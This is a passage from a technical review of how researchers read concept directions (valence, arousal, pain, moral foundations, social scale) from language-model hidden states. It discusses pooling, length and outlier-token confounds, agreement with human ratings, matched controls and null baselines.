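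Averaging did slightly worse for truthfulness and slightly better for sentiment, although none of the gains for sentiment were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because sentiment is spread over the whole review. Taking the highest-scoring token did worst throughout, but the comparison put this method at a slight disadvantage because they computed the axis from last tokens and then applied that axis to every token.

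*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), the largest comparison, tested 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three models, mostly with passages of 300 to 500 tokens. Averaging scored 0.770 overall, and using only the last token scored 0.764. Averaging did better in Mistral 7B (0.768 against 0.751) but worse in Llama 3.1 8B (0.767 against 0.777). The method used to compute the axis mattered far more, with the best method scoring about 0.15 higher than the worst.

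*PoolBench* reveals less about concepts that depend on a few words. Scores for hedging and causation averaged around 0.4, which is worse than guessing. Agarwal made the negative examples by removing the relevant words from the positive ones, so each text had a near-identical twin with the opposite label. A probe trained on one twin will probably tend to misclassify the other.

Other comparisons also show no method that is best in general. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found no advantage for averaging in two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token was best for detecting environmental topics, and taking the maximum was best for social and governance topics. All these scores measure how well a method separates two groups at a given layer, so two methods with equal scores can still produce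 trajectories with different shapes.

### Text length and the shared mean vector

Averages over long texts differ from averages over short ones for reasons that have nothing to do with content. One is that the hidden states at a given layer tend to share a large common vector $\mu$. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model the state of each token as $\mu$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. Averaging over $n$ tokens leaves $\mu$ intact and divides the typical size of the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. The cosine between the averages of two texts with $m$ and $n$ tokens is then about

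$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\rho/m\right)\left(1+\rho/n\right)}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

which rises with both lengths. In a test on random vectors, Mitra and Kumar used 4,096 dimensions, $\sigma = 1$ and a common vector of length 10, which makes $\rho$ about 41. With these values the formula gives a cosine of 0.20 for two texts of 10 tokens and 0.71 for two texts of 100, although the "texts" are pure noise. Real tokens are not independent of one another, but the effect also appears in real models. In Mistral 7B, the ratio of the two lengths accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in similarity between English sentences and their French translations, and for 33 per cent with German.

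Under the same model, the expected position of an averaged state on an axis is $u \cdot \mu$ whatever the length of the text, and longer texts cluster more tightly around that value. The cosine with the axis depends on text length, because the norm of the averaged state shrinks as the noise cancels. In the example above, the norm falls from about 22.6 for 10 tokens to 11.9 for 100. A text at position 2 would therefore have a cosine of 0.09 with the axis at 10 tokens and 0.17 at 100. This is a good reason to prefer the inner product when texts differ in length.

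The usual way to remove the common vector is centring, which means estimating $\mu$ from a broad sample at the same layer and subtracting it from every state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly subtracts the average state over a list of nouns when building concept vectors. In Mitra and Kumar's model, centring reduces the expected cosine between two noise texts to zero at any text length. Averaged state vectors still get shorter as texts get longer, so their cosines with an axis can still vary with text length.

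Length can also be a confound. The made-up claims about research methods in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) were systematically shorter than the plausible ones, and a classifier given only the length separated the two with a score of 0.81. When the researchers removed the direction in the hidden states that best predicted length, their original probe's score on new subject areas fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Some of that drop may come from losing information about plausibility that correlated with length, so it is hard to tell how much the probe had relied on length.

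Matching lengths in advance avoids this problem. Agarwal kept each rewritten passage within 25 tokens of its original. In the public project that built a direction for considerate behaviour, the researchers matched the lengths of paired texts to within about one word on average. They read only the last token because they expected averaging to reintroduce a length signal.

### Outlier tokens

In many current models, a few tokens have hidden states that are far longer than all the others, and a handful of coordinates account for most of that length. Researchers call these extreme values massive activations. The first token of a text is almost always such an outlier. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models in first position, and in each model more than 98 per cent of the tokens became outliers.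 Full stops and line breaks can become outliers too.

The first token's outliers have little to do with its meaning. The token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. This pushes its state towards a direction that an early MLP block strongly amplifies. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the trigger to a single coordinate of that block's input, which is coordinate 894 in Llama 3.2 1B. In one sequence of five random tokens, its value was 8.8 for the first token, a Czech word, and at most about 1 for the others. The resulting outliers in this model can reach a magnitude of around 400. Mao and colleagues found such a coordinate in six models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

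One outlier can dominate an average. If the first token has position 100 on an axis and all the others have position 0, the average is 10 for a text of 10 tokens and 1 for a text of 100, so ranking texts by their averages would sort them by length.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the properties of outlier tokens stay highly consistent across inputs. If all the texts have the same length, the outlier therefore adds almost the same vector to every average, and a difference of means nearly cancels it. If the lengths differ, part of it remains. Let $o$ be the outlier's hidden state, and suppose that the positive examples have 50 tokens each and the negative ones 100. The difference of means then contains $o/50 - o/100 = o/100$, so the axis points partly towards the outlier.

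Outliers can also distort the shape of a trajectory, because they exist only in the intermediate layers. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the MLP block in layer 7 creates them and the MLP blocks in the last two layers cancel them. A curve averaged over all tokens may therefore jump at layer 7, stay level and drop at the end, whatever the text is about. A reader could easily mistake this plateau for evidence that the model represents the concept in those layers.

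The simplest remedy is to drop the first token. This loses almost no information, because its state can't contain anything about the rest of the text. The first token's state scored 0.502 in *PoolBench*. Centring is not enough, since the outlier's share of the average depends on the length of the text. Averaging the cosines of individual tokens, as Jiang and colleagues do, limits the outlier's effect. Outliers at full stops and line breaks are harder to handle, and the only safe approach is to check the length of every token's hidden state.

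The right treatment depends on the model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation step after each block. Its largest hidden-state value was 520, compared with 3,818 for the standard design, and it predicted text slightly better.

Published descriptions often leave out such details. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions that separate prompts announcing a test from ordinary prompts, and compared 12 implementations of the published method that all fitted its description. They differed in whether they dropped the start token and blank tokens, which layers they included, whether they cut off long prompts and how they encoded line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance in the final scores, over ten times as much as the differences between models.

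### Two people and the order of events

Averaging discards information that removing outliers and matching lengths doesn't restore. Consider "At dinner Ana was delighted and Ben was furious", and the same sentence with the names swapped. Both contain the same tokens in a different order, so their averages are identical before the first layer. In later layers attention mixes in context and the averages can differ, but a reader still can't determine from a valence position near zero who is furious, or whether the dinner was angry or dull.

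Reading the state at "Ana" doesn't help either, because at that point the model has not yet processed "delighted". The earliest useful place to look is a later mention of Ana, where a model can retrieve her emotion from the earlier text.

The order of events is easier to recover. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to follow six emotions through short computer-generated stories. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was so far. They averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, and rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. In a separate run without the questions, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of each sentence.

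Linear probes at layer 9 predicted the ratings from these states with a typical error of 0.09. Whether that is a good result depends on how much the ratings vary, because a probe could have a low error on a rare emotion by always predicting a low rating.

In one story, a boy named Samuel finds a lantern and falls into a hole, and the happiness rating drops. Four sentences later he finds creatures trapped in a cave, and sadness rises. He frees them, and by the end happiness has risen again and sadness has fallen. An average over the story's 11 sentences would show middling happiness, much like a story in which nothing happens. The last token alone would mostly reflect the happy ending. *Meandering on Manifolds*, an account of the same work by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes the successive states as a path across a curved surface of emotions. Two stories whose paths cross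 the same regions in opposite orders can have similar averages.

Reading hidden states sentence by sentence still doesn't show which character feels an emotion. Bigelow and colleagues note that their concepts apply to the story as a whole, not to particular characters. When Samuel finds the creatures "scared and alone", a high position on the fear axis could reflect the creatures' fear, Samuel's fear, or the mood of the scene.

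The states at the ends of sentences also encode the sentence's number in the story, so part of any movement along an axis may reflect progress through the story. For the same reason, text length may still have an effect even when only the last token is kept. Comparing stories with opposite emotional arcs at the same sentence number could separate emotion from progress. If the axis tracks emotion, the two stories should move in opposite directions along it.

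## Do positions on these axes agree with human judgements?

The simplest way to check a concept axis is to have people rate words or texts on the concept and compare their ratings with the items' positions on the axis. Researchers usually report the correlation r, which is 1 if ratings and positions fall exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. For valence, r is around 0.7 to 0.8. Agreement on arousal is lower and varies more, and the evidence for social and moral axes is weaker still.

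### Thirty-two scales and 360 words

Kozlowski and Boutyline make the broadest comparison. Their human data come from a recent online survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population. Each person rated only some of the words on some of the scales, and each word received about 24 ratings per scale. The 360 words and 20 of the scales come from a study published in 1958. The new survey added 16 scales for social attributes, such as free to unfree and equal to unequal. Kozlowski and Boutyline dropped four scales that nearly duplicated others.

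On each of the remaining 32 scales, the average human ratings of the words correlated positively with the words' positions on the matching axis, in both Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. The strongest correlations were above 0.8 and the weakest just above 0.3. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that a straight-line fit accounts for, which here ranges from about 9 to about 64 per cent. The larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one.

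Disagreement among the raters limits how high such a correlation can go. If two individual raters correlate at $\rho$ and the survey averages $k$ of them, the highest correlation that any measurement can be expected to reach with the average is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

With 24 raters and $\rho = 0.1$, the limit is 0.85. Even with $\rho = 0.02$, where people hardly agree, it is 0.57. Noise in the ratings is therefore unlikely to explain a correlation near 0.3. On those scales the axis probably misses much of what people judge.

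Kozlowski and Boutyline also compared the relations between scales. If people tend to rate beautiful things as soft, the scales beautiful–ugly and soft–hard are correlated in the survey. The cosine between two axes turned out to be a good predictor of the correlation between the two matching scales. This is a different test from the first one. For two axes with unit vectors $a$ and $b$, the correlation between the words' positions is

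$$r_{ab} = \frac{a^{\top}\Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{(a^{\top}\Sigma\, a)(b^{\top}\Sigma\, b)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the words' hidden states. It equals the cosine only if the states spread equally in every direction. The correlation depends on which words the researcher chose, whereas the cosine depends only on the antonym pairs that define the axes. Both matched the survey.

### Why evaluation dominates

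Evaluation (good or bad) dominates in the new survey, as it did in Osgood's ratings. Kozlowski and Boutyline ran a principal component analysis on the survey and found that three components accounted for most of the variation across the 32 scales. Three components also accounted for over 70 per cent of the variation in the words' positions on the model's axes. The share was lower for the axis vectors themselves, but still several times what perpendicular axes would give.

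The first component was evaluation in both the survey and the models. The second and third components did not match well individually. The three-dimensional spaces spanned by the components were similar, but only after a procedure rotated both to agree as closely as possible. With just 32 scales to fit, some of that agreement would arise by chance. The evidence is therefore much better for a shared evaluation component than for shared potency and activity components.

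A modest overlap between scales is enough to produce one dominant component. Suppose that every pair of the 32 scales correlated at 0.2. The first component would then account for

$$\frac{1 + 31 \times 0.2}{32} = 22.5\%$$

of the variation, and each of the other 31 for only 2.5 per cent.

The overlap falls on evaluation because most descriptive opposites have a preferable end. People would rather be wise than foolish, and would rather hear something true than untrue. Raters who like a thing also tend to rate it favourably in other respects, which psychologists call the halo effect. Writers do the same, so words of praise occur near each other, and a model trained on text gives them related vectors. The choice of scales adds to the overlap, since many of the social scales in the new survey have an obvious good end. Scales about shape and position would presumably have a weaker evaluation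 component.

This makes moderate correlations hard to interpret. Suppose that human ratings of words from foolish to wise and positions on a foolish–wise axis each correlate at 0.7 with evaluation, and have nothing else in common. They will still correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A correlation in the lower half of the range that Kozlowski and Boutyline found could therefore come from evaluation alone. Removing evaluation from both the ratings and the positions before correlating them would show whether anything specific to wisdom is left.

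### Valence and arousal

Evaluation is itself the concept of interest when the axis is valence, and here the agreement is strongest. The main results are these:

| Comparison | Items | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues, first two components in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 emotions | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Sun and colleagues, fitted axes in Llama 3.1 8B | 44,728 words | 0.71 | 0.23 |
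| Sun and colleagues, ratings given by three models when asked | 44,728 words | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.44 to 0.55 |

The two components in the first row accounted for 26 and 15 per cent of the variation among all 171 emotion vectors. At some layers, arousal was spread over the second and third components, so the second component doesn't represent the same thing at every layer. Only 45 emotions had human ratings, so the correlations are imprecise, with standard 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 0.68 to 0.89 for valence and about 0.46 to 0.80 for arousal.

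Emotion names are easy cases, because people chose them to label feelings. Sun and colleagues tested 44,728 words from a large lexicon of human ratings that covers ordinary English vocabulary. They ran each word through the model on its own and projected the hidden state at its last token onto valence and arousal axes fitted to 27 emotions. Of the model's 32 layers, agreement with the ratings was highest at layer 6 for valence and layer 7 for arousal. They report that both correlations are highly significant, with p-values below $10^{-16}$, but with this many words a correlation of 0.04 would pass the same threshold. The arousal correlation was 0.23, so the axis accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in arousal ratings.

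Sun and colleagues attribute the weak result for arousal to the missing context: how exciting something is depends on the situation, which a single word doesn't supply. That can't be the whole explanation. The human raters had no context either, and when the researchers simply asked the models to rate the same isolated words, the answers agreed with human arousal ratings about twice as well as the axis did. The models evidently have information about arousal that the axis fails to pick up. One possible reason is that the axis came from whole Reddit comments labelled by emotion, and the direction that fits them may not suit single words. (The stated ratings may also have had an unfair advantage, since published word ratings could have been in the models' training data.)

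*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* compares a whole arrangement of emotions with human ratings, without using a named axis. Choi and Weber had models classify Reddit comments by emotion and kept the hidden states for the comments classified correctly. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier on these states and treated its accuracy as a distance, so emotions that are harder to tell apart count as closer. They then used multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, to turn the distances at each layer into a two-dimensional map.

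The researchers compared each map with human valence and arousal ratings of 17 emotion words, after rotating and evenly scaling it to fit the ratings as closely as possible. To estimate the fit expected by chance, they shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times and repeated the procedure. The real fit was significant at the 5 per cent level in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, 17 of 32 in Mistral 7B (including all of the last 14) and 34 of 80 in Llama 3 70B. Chance alone would give about two significant layers in each of the smaller models and four in the largest. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so Gemma's 36 significant layers amount to far fewer than 36 independent confirmations.

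The maps also had the V shape that psychologists find in human ratings. Neutral sits at the point of the V, and arousal rises towards both the pleasant and unpleasant ends.

This result does not identify a valence direction, because the fit allows any rotation. A map with valence running diagonally would score as well as one with valence running from left to right. The comments were also unusually clear cases, since the three models classified only 14 to 21 per cent of them correctly. Choi and Weber's analysis averaged over the whole prompt, including its last tokens, where the model is about to name the emotion. Part of the map may therefore reflect similarities between the emotion words, which is a weaker finding than a map of the feelings in the comments.

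### How much of this is already in the statistics of text

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find their correlations with human ratings particularly surprising. They expected a simple embedding model to show similar structure when applied to their emotion stories, or even to the emotion words alone. They describe the comparison as a sanity check on their vectors.

That modesty is justified because researchers were already placing words on human-like scales in 2018 with word embeddings, which have no layers of computation. Kozlowski and Boutyline cite later evidence that the vectors a language model assigns to its tokens before the first layer have much the same structure. The early peak for valence in Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 6 of 32, is also consistent with this, since a model can look up a word's general pleasantness without further computation.

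Agreement with word ratings is evidence that the direction orders those words roughly as people do, which gives its label some justification. It is also evidence that the contexts in which words occur contain enough information to produce that order. The correlation would be the same whether the model computes valence in its middle layers and relies on it, or inherits it from the token vectors and never uses it. Agreement on single words also doesn't show whether the direction works for sentences in which a pleasant word has an unpleasant meaning, such as "a wonderful way to ruin a weekend".

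"Human judgement" in these studies also means an average. The positions of the 360 words match the mean ratings of US respondents, and a word that half the respondents love and half hate would get the same mean rating as one they all feel indifferent about.

### From extreme words to similar texts

Whole sentences are a harder test. Radwan applied the valence axis built from nine emotion averages to SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that people have labelled positive or negative. In Llama 3 8B, the axis ranked a random positive sentence above a random negative one 77.2 per cent of the time, compared with 82.8 per cent for a classifier trained on 6,920 labelled sentences.

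Radwan describes this as 93 per cent of supervised performance, but guessing already scores 0.5. The axis improves on guessing by 0.272 and the supervised classifier by 0.328, so the axis achieves 83 per cent of the supervised improvement. The supervised classifier was also probably weak. In another experiment in the same paper, Radwan trained a classifier on only 2,000 sentences, using pooled hidden states from the same model, and it labelled 88 per cent of sentences correctly. Accuracy that high normally goes with a score well above 0.9. The axis method also needed at least 20 or so short texts per emotion to do clearly better than chance, and an axis built from the nine emotion words alone scored 0.50.

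A correlation of 0.8 over words and mediocre performance on sentences are quite compatible. To see why, measure ratings and positions in standard deviations and suppose that

$$\text{position} = 0.8 \times \text{rating} + \text{error}$$

where the error has a standard deviation of 0.6. The correlation is then exactly 0.8. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the axis puts two items in the right order depends on how far apart people rate them:

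| Difference in human rating (standard deviations) | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 54% |

The axis almost never confuses "wedding" with "funeral", but for two mildly favourable reviews it is only a little better than a coin toss. The correlation itself also shrinks when the items are more alike. If a set of texts varies only a fraction $u$ as much in its ratings, and the error stays the same, a correlation of $r$ becomes

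$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

For $r = 0.8$ and texts that vary a quarter as much, this gives 0.32. Statisticians call the effect restriction of range.

The same correlation can occur even when an axis completely fails to distinguish between words within a group. Suppose half the words in a set have an average rating and position of +1, and the other half have averages of −1. Within each half, ratings and positions vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The overall correlation is then 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, although the axis only separates the two halves.

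The usual test sets make such problems more likely. The 360-word list consists of words picked because they varied strongly on several psychological inventories, and SST-2 omits neutral sentences. Researchers can check by computing the correlation separately for the positive and the negative items, or by testing the axis on texts that are as similar to one another as the ones they plan to study. Without such a check, a trajectory plot can support a claim that condolence letters lie below wedding speeches, but a small gap between the curves of two polite emails may well be noise.

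### Ordered levels in place of ratings

For social concepts, suitable human ratings are often lacking. Qin and colleagues built the granularity axis for social roles and assigned the 75 roles to five levels themselves, 15 to each. For example, they placed a central bank governor on the fourth level and a head of state on the fifth.

Levels like these can stand in for ratings if the test uses only their order, as Spearman's rank correlation does. It replaces the 75 positions on the axis with the ranks 1 to 75, gives the 15 roles on each level their average rank, and correlates the two sets of ranks. Because of the ties, even an axis that sorted every role into the right level would score only 0.98. The granularity axis scored 0.947 in Qwen3-8B and 0.946 in Llama 3.1 8B.

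These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because 60 of the 75 roles, all but the middle level, were used to compute the axis. Each of those roles' vectors shifts the axis in a way that helps place that role at the correct end. In a space of thousands of dimensions, that effect alone can separate two groups of 30 vectors drawn at random. The third level's middle position is also weak evidence, because roles unrelated to scale would often land in the middle too.

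Better evidence comes from order that the calculation did not build in. The average positions were as follows (hidden states differ in length between models, so only the pattern within each row is meaningful):

| Model | Individual | Group | Organisation | Institution | Nation or global actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5 | 11.1 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

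Individuals and groups were a single category in the calculation, yet their averages are far apart and in the expected order in both models. Qin and colleagues also tested an axis built with some of the roles held out. The rank correlation was still about 0.93, although the five averages in Qwen were no longer all in the expected order.

The two highest levels, institutions and nations, are about 3 per cent of the whole range apart, whereas individuals and groups are nearly half the range apart. Qin and colleagues conclude that the models merge institutions and nations into one region. The levels give only an order, not distances, so they can't be used to tell whether this differs from human judgement. If people rated the roles from 0 to 100, they might also put a central bank governor very close to a head of state.

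The axis could also partly track formality, because roles on the low levels mostly have everyday descriptions, such as "single parent", and those on the high levels have official titles. Independent ratings would help with this problem. The rank correlation was 0.86 among the everyday roles alone and 0.81 among the more specific and titled roles, so formality is unlikely to explain the whole result. The order was less reliable within some subject areas. In both models, the averages for a series of related roles in economics did not rise from level to level.

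### Moral foundations

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested moral axes against labels that people had given to Reddit posts. They took their concepts from moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios, most written by a language model and checked by people, and computed an axis at every layer as a difference of means. Scenarios about breaches of ordinary social norms served as a control. They then projected the posts onto the axes in seven base models and the instruction-tuned version of each.

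The axes only weakly separated posts about a moral foundation from control posts. At the best layer in each base model, the median score ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. The best base model, Qwen2.5 7B, averaged 0.66 over the five foundations, which means that a post about a foundation ranked above a control post about two times in three. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Yu and colleagues chose the best layer using the same posts. All 35 combinations of base model and foundation showed some separation, so the axes contain some information about the labels. This is a much more limited claim than Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the models encode moral concepts in a way that matches human judgement.

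It is unclear how much of the weakness comes from the models. The scenarios average about 13 words and all have the same form, while people on Reddit write in many styles and often discuss morality indirectly. An axis that works on the scenarios may transfer badly to Reddit posts. Disagreement over labels is a less likely cause, because Yu and colleagues kept only posts with a single label that the annotators were confident about.

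At some layers the axes pointed the wrong way, so that posts about a foundation had a lower typical position than control posts. Averaged over the five foundations, this happened at 33 per cent of layers in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 4 per cent in the instruction-tuned version. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 25 per cent for the base version and 3 per cent for the instruction-tuned version. Someone plotting a trajectory for a base model could therefore see a post about cruelty dip towards the "uncaring" end at layers where the axis fails on real text.

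The relations between foundations did not follow the theory either. The classic theory groups care and fairness as concerns about individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as concerns that bind a group. Yu and colleagues measured how well the models separate posts about one foundation from posts about another. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and in 12, sanctity stood apart from the other four foundations.

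They point out that the two classic groups don't appear consistently in surveys from different cultures, and advise against treating the result as a test of the theory. The most practical finding for anyone who wants to use the axes is that they barely separate posts about loyalty from posts about authority. In all 14 models, the average gap between the two kinds of post was at most about a quarter of the spread within each kind, so a post's position would hardly help a reader tell which of the two it was about.

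## How can one tell whether an axis measures its concept or something correlated with it?

Texts about pain are also unpleasant, often mention bodies and share a vocabulary. An axis built from them could respond to any of these properties and still agree well with human ratings of pain. To find out which property it responds to, researchers need texts that have some of these properties but not others. They also need to know how high the same procedure would score if the model had learned nothing about the concept.

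### Matched controls

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pain direction in 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 200 short sentences, 20 in each of ten categories. Five categories describe pain in a broad sense: injury, grief, humiliation, acting against one's values and repeated failure. The other five are controls: fear, negative emotion (mainly anger and disgust), bad events in the world, harmless bodily sensations and neutral statements. Most of the controls share one property with pain. Every sentence ends with "I feel:", and the researchers read the hidden state at the colon. The axis is the average hidden state for the pain sentences minus the average for the controls.

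On held-out sentences, a random pain sentence scored higher on the pain axis than a random control between 91 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. An axis that measured only unpleasantness would rank the pain sentence higher about 70 per cent of the time, because it would do so half the time against the three unpleasant control categories and every time against the other two. The axis also separated pain from a separate set of intensely positive experiences, so emotional intensity doesn't explain the result either.

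Another set describes injuries and states that the person feels no pain. If the axis measured injury, these sentences would score as high as the pain sentences. In standard deviations, the pain sentences averaged +0.7 to +0.9 and the painless injuries −0.4 to +0.3. In every model, the painless injuries scored below pain but above all the other controls. Tagliabue and colleagues call injury a minor confound, but that understates it for some models. With the ordinary controls at about −0.7 to −0.9, a painless injury at +0.3 is two thirds of the way from the controls to pain. The effect shrank when they averaged over all tokens rather than using the last token, perhaps because the last token comes so soon after the words that deny the pain.

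Low cosines between axes are weaker evidence of a distinct concept. The pain axis had an average cosine of only 0.12 with a fear axis and 0.21 with a negative-emotion axis, but the subtraction accounts for much of that. Suppose that, measured from the neutral category, every unpleasant category contains a shared component $a$ and a component of its own, all perpendicular and of length one. Pain is then $a + p$ and fear is $a + f$, and their cosine is 0.5. Write $n$, $w$ and $b$ for the components specific to negative emotion, bad events and bodily sensation. Subtracting the average of the five controls from pain gives

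$$(a + p) - \tfrac{1}{5}\left(3a + f + n + w + b\right) = 0.4a + p - 0.2\,(f + n + w + b)$$

which has a cosine of 0.12 with $a + f$. The hidden states are the same in both cases. When Tagliabue and colleagues measured all the axes from the neutral sentences instead, the cosine with fear rose to 0.58 and the cosine with negative emotion to 0.77. On that measure, pain is closer to negative emotion than fear is (0.66).

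Subtracting controls removes a confound only if the controls contain it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) compared the pain direction in Llama 3.1 8B with directions for other emotions and found a cosine of 0.24 with joy and 0.16 with anger. The higher cosine with joy is odd. A likely reason is that the pain controls include anger but not joy, so subtracting them removes part of the anger from the pain direction.

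Even an axis that passes these tests can behave unexpectedly on other texts. Tagliabue and colleagues also measured 420 short conversations in 21 categories, at the token where the model is about to reply. Conversations in which the user manipulates or insults the model scored high on the axis. Those in which users describe their own physical pain, such as from a kidney stone, scored lowest, below casual chat. The researchers think the axis tracks harm to the model itself, though they acknowledge that it might track the pain of whoever speaks next. Either way, someone who used the axis at that token to find users in pain would rank the users describing physical pain last.

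### Changing the words

Held-out texts from the same source usually have the same quirks as the training texts. A public research project showed how much this matters by following directions for harmful requests through the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released many intermediate versions. For each of seven kinds of harm, such as violence or privacy violation, the direction was the average of harmful prompts minus the average of harmless ones from a different collection. On new prompts from the same two collections, scores were very high even for the earliest versions, before the model could have learned what harm is. (A score of 0.5 is again chance level.)

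The researchers then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words. Some scores for early versions of OLMo fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum even in the untrained network, so the rewriting must have left some other cue. The researchers also tested pairs of prompts that had the same structure and differed only in their harmful content. The untrained network scored near chance on these pairs, as it should. Scores for early versions rose again when the harmless prompts were paraphrases with a different sentence structure.

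The trained model still scored well on reworded prompts, so it probably represents more than vocabulary. The original test could not show this, because an untrained network also passed it.

One can measure the contribution of vocabulary with less computation by leaving out the language model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the pain analysis with word embeddings, representing each sentence by the average of its word vectors. Pain sentences scored 0.85 to 0.88 against the controls, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 in the language models. The cosines with fear and negative emotion were again low, and they again rose when the baseline changed. None of these results therefore requires a network that processes sentences.

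The language models did outperform word vectors in some respects. Word vectors separated pain from intensely positive experiences only weakly, with scores of 0.66 to 0.71. In a similar later comparison, Tagliabue and colleagues tested two pain axes, one from freely worded sentences and one from rigid templates. The axes had a cosine of 0.61 in the language models but only 0.14 to 0.30 in word embeddings. As Barenholtz notes, fixed word vectors are a weak model of word associations, and a better model might close more of the gap.

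A story can convey a concept without naming it and still contain vocabulary associated with it. A story about desperation, for example, will often mention debts, arrests and divorces. Sofroniew and colleagues generated their emotion stories with instructions that forbade the emotion word and its synonyms. Barenholtz used averaged word vectors to classify stories that another researcher had generated with the same instructions for 12 emotions. This method assigned 41 to 51 per cent of the held-out stories to the right emotion, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing.

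### Changing one number

Comparing near-identical texts avoids most of these problems. Sofroniew and colleagues used templates such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and changed only the number. In another version, a user says that the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. A life-threatening dose of 8,000 mg gave a higher position on the "terrified" vector than a safe dose of 1,000 mg. The two prompts have the same length, topic and grammar, and differ in only one token.

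The vector might still respond to the digit itself. A researcher can check this by making the same change where a larger number is good news, for example savings of 1,000 or 8,000 dollars. If hidden states were only averages of fixed word vectors, replacing 1 with 8 in a text of $n$ tokens would move the position by

$$\frac{u \cdot (v_8 - v_1)}{n}$$

whatever the rest of the text was about. The digit can't be the explanation if the position rises for the overdose and not for the savings.

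Telling fear from danger is harder. An overdose is dangerous whether or not anyone is afraid, and the user in the template feels fine. To separate the two, a researcher would need examples of danger without fear, such as a toddler happily playing with a loaded gun, and of fear without danger, such as an actor with stage fright.

### Ordinary documents

All the tests so far use texts written for the purpose. One can also project a large collection of ordinary documents onto the axis and read the passages with the highest positions. Sofroniew and colleagues did this for their emotion vectors, and the top passages illustrated the right emotions.

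Their classifier for hidden emotions, described earlier, failed the same test, because its top passages contained little recognisable emotion. These were its results on the five kinds of held-out dialogue:

| Type of dialogue | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| The speaker expresses the emotion | 71% |
| The speaker hides it | 76% |
| The speaker discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| The speaker writes a story | 76% |
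| The speaker discusses other people | 83% |

The table gives reason for doubt, since one would expect an expressed emotion to be easier to detect than a hidden one. On ordinary documents, the classifier's values were very low overall. The researchers suggest that if a model tracks a character's lasting emotional state, it does so nonlinearly or retrieves the emotion when needed, so no single direction represents it at every token.

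Reading the top-scoring passages tests only the extreme end of the axis, and a reader who knows the label can easily find it in an ambiguous passage. A fairer test would mix high-, middle- and low-scoring passages and ask readers who don't know the label to sort them.

### What to compare a score with

A score of 0.9 means little until one knows what the same procedure gives when the concept is absent. Researchers call such a comparison a null. The common ones rule out different explanations:

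| Null | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of the same length | Almost any direction would score as well | The axis measures a correlated concept |
| Shuffled labels | The procedure finds a difference in any two groups | The groups differ in length, topic or source |
| Nonsense words in place of content words | Grammar and sentence pattern produce the axis | Vocabulary or topic produces it |
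| A random label for each word | The probe has simply memorised words | The real labels follow some other property of the text |
| An untrained network | Word identity and the network's design are enough | The network has learned a correlated concept |
| Axes for other concepts | Many concepts share one general contrast | The axis measures a concept not on the list |

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced the null that assigns random labels to words, which they called a control task. If a probe learns arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the hidden states.

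*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* compares its axis, the first principal component of nine emotion averages, with several controls. The axis scored 0.83 on film-review sentences, while random directions scored about 0.51. When the researchers replaced every content word in the nine emotion stories with an invented word and kept the grammar, the resulting axis scored 0.52. They call this their most decisive control because it shows that the axis comes from the stories' meaning. But the invented words remove each story's topic and vocabulary as well as its valence, so the control can't show which of these the axis measures.

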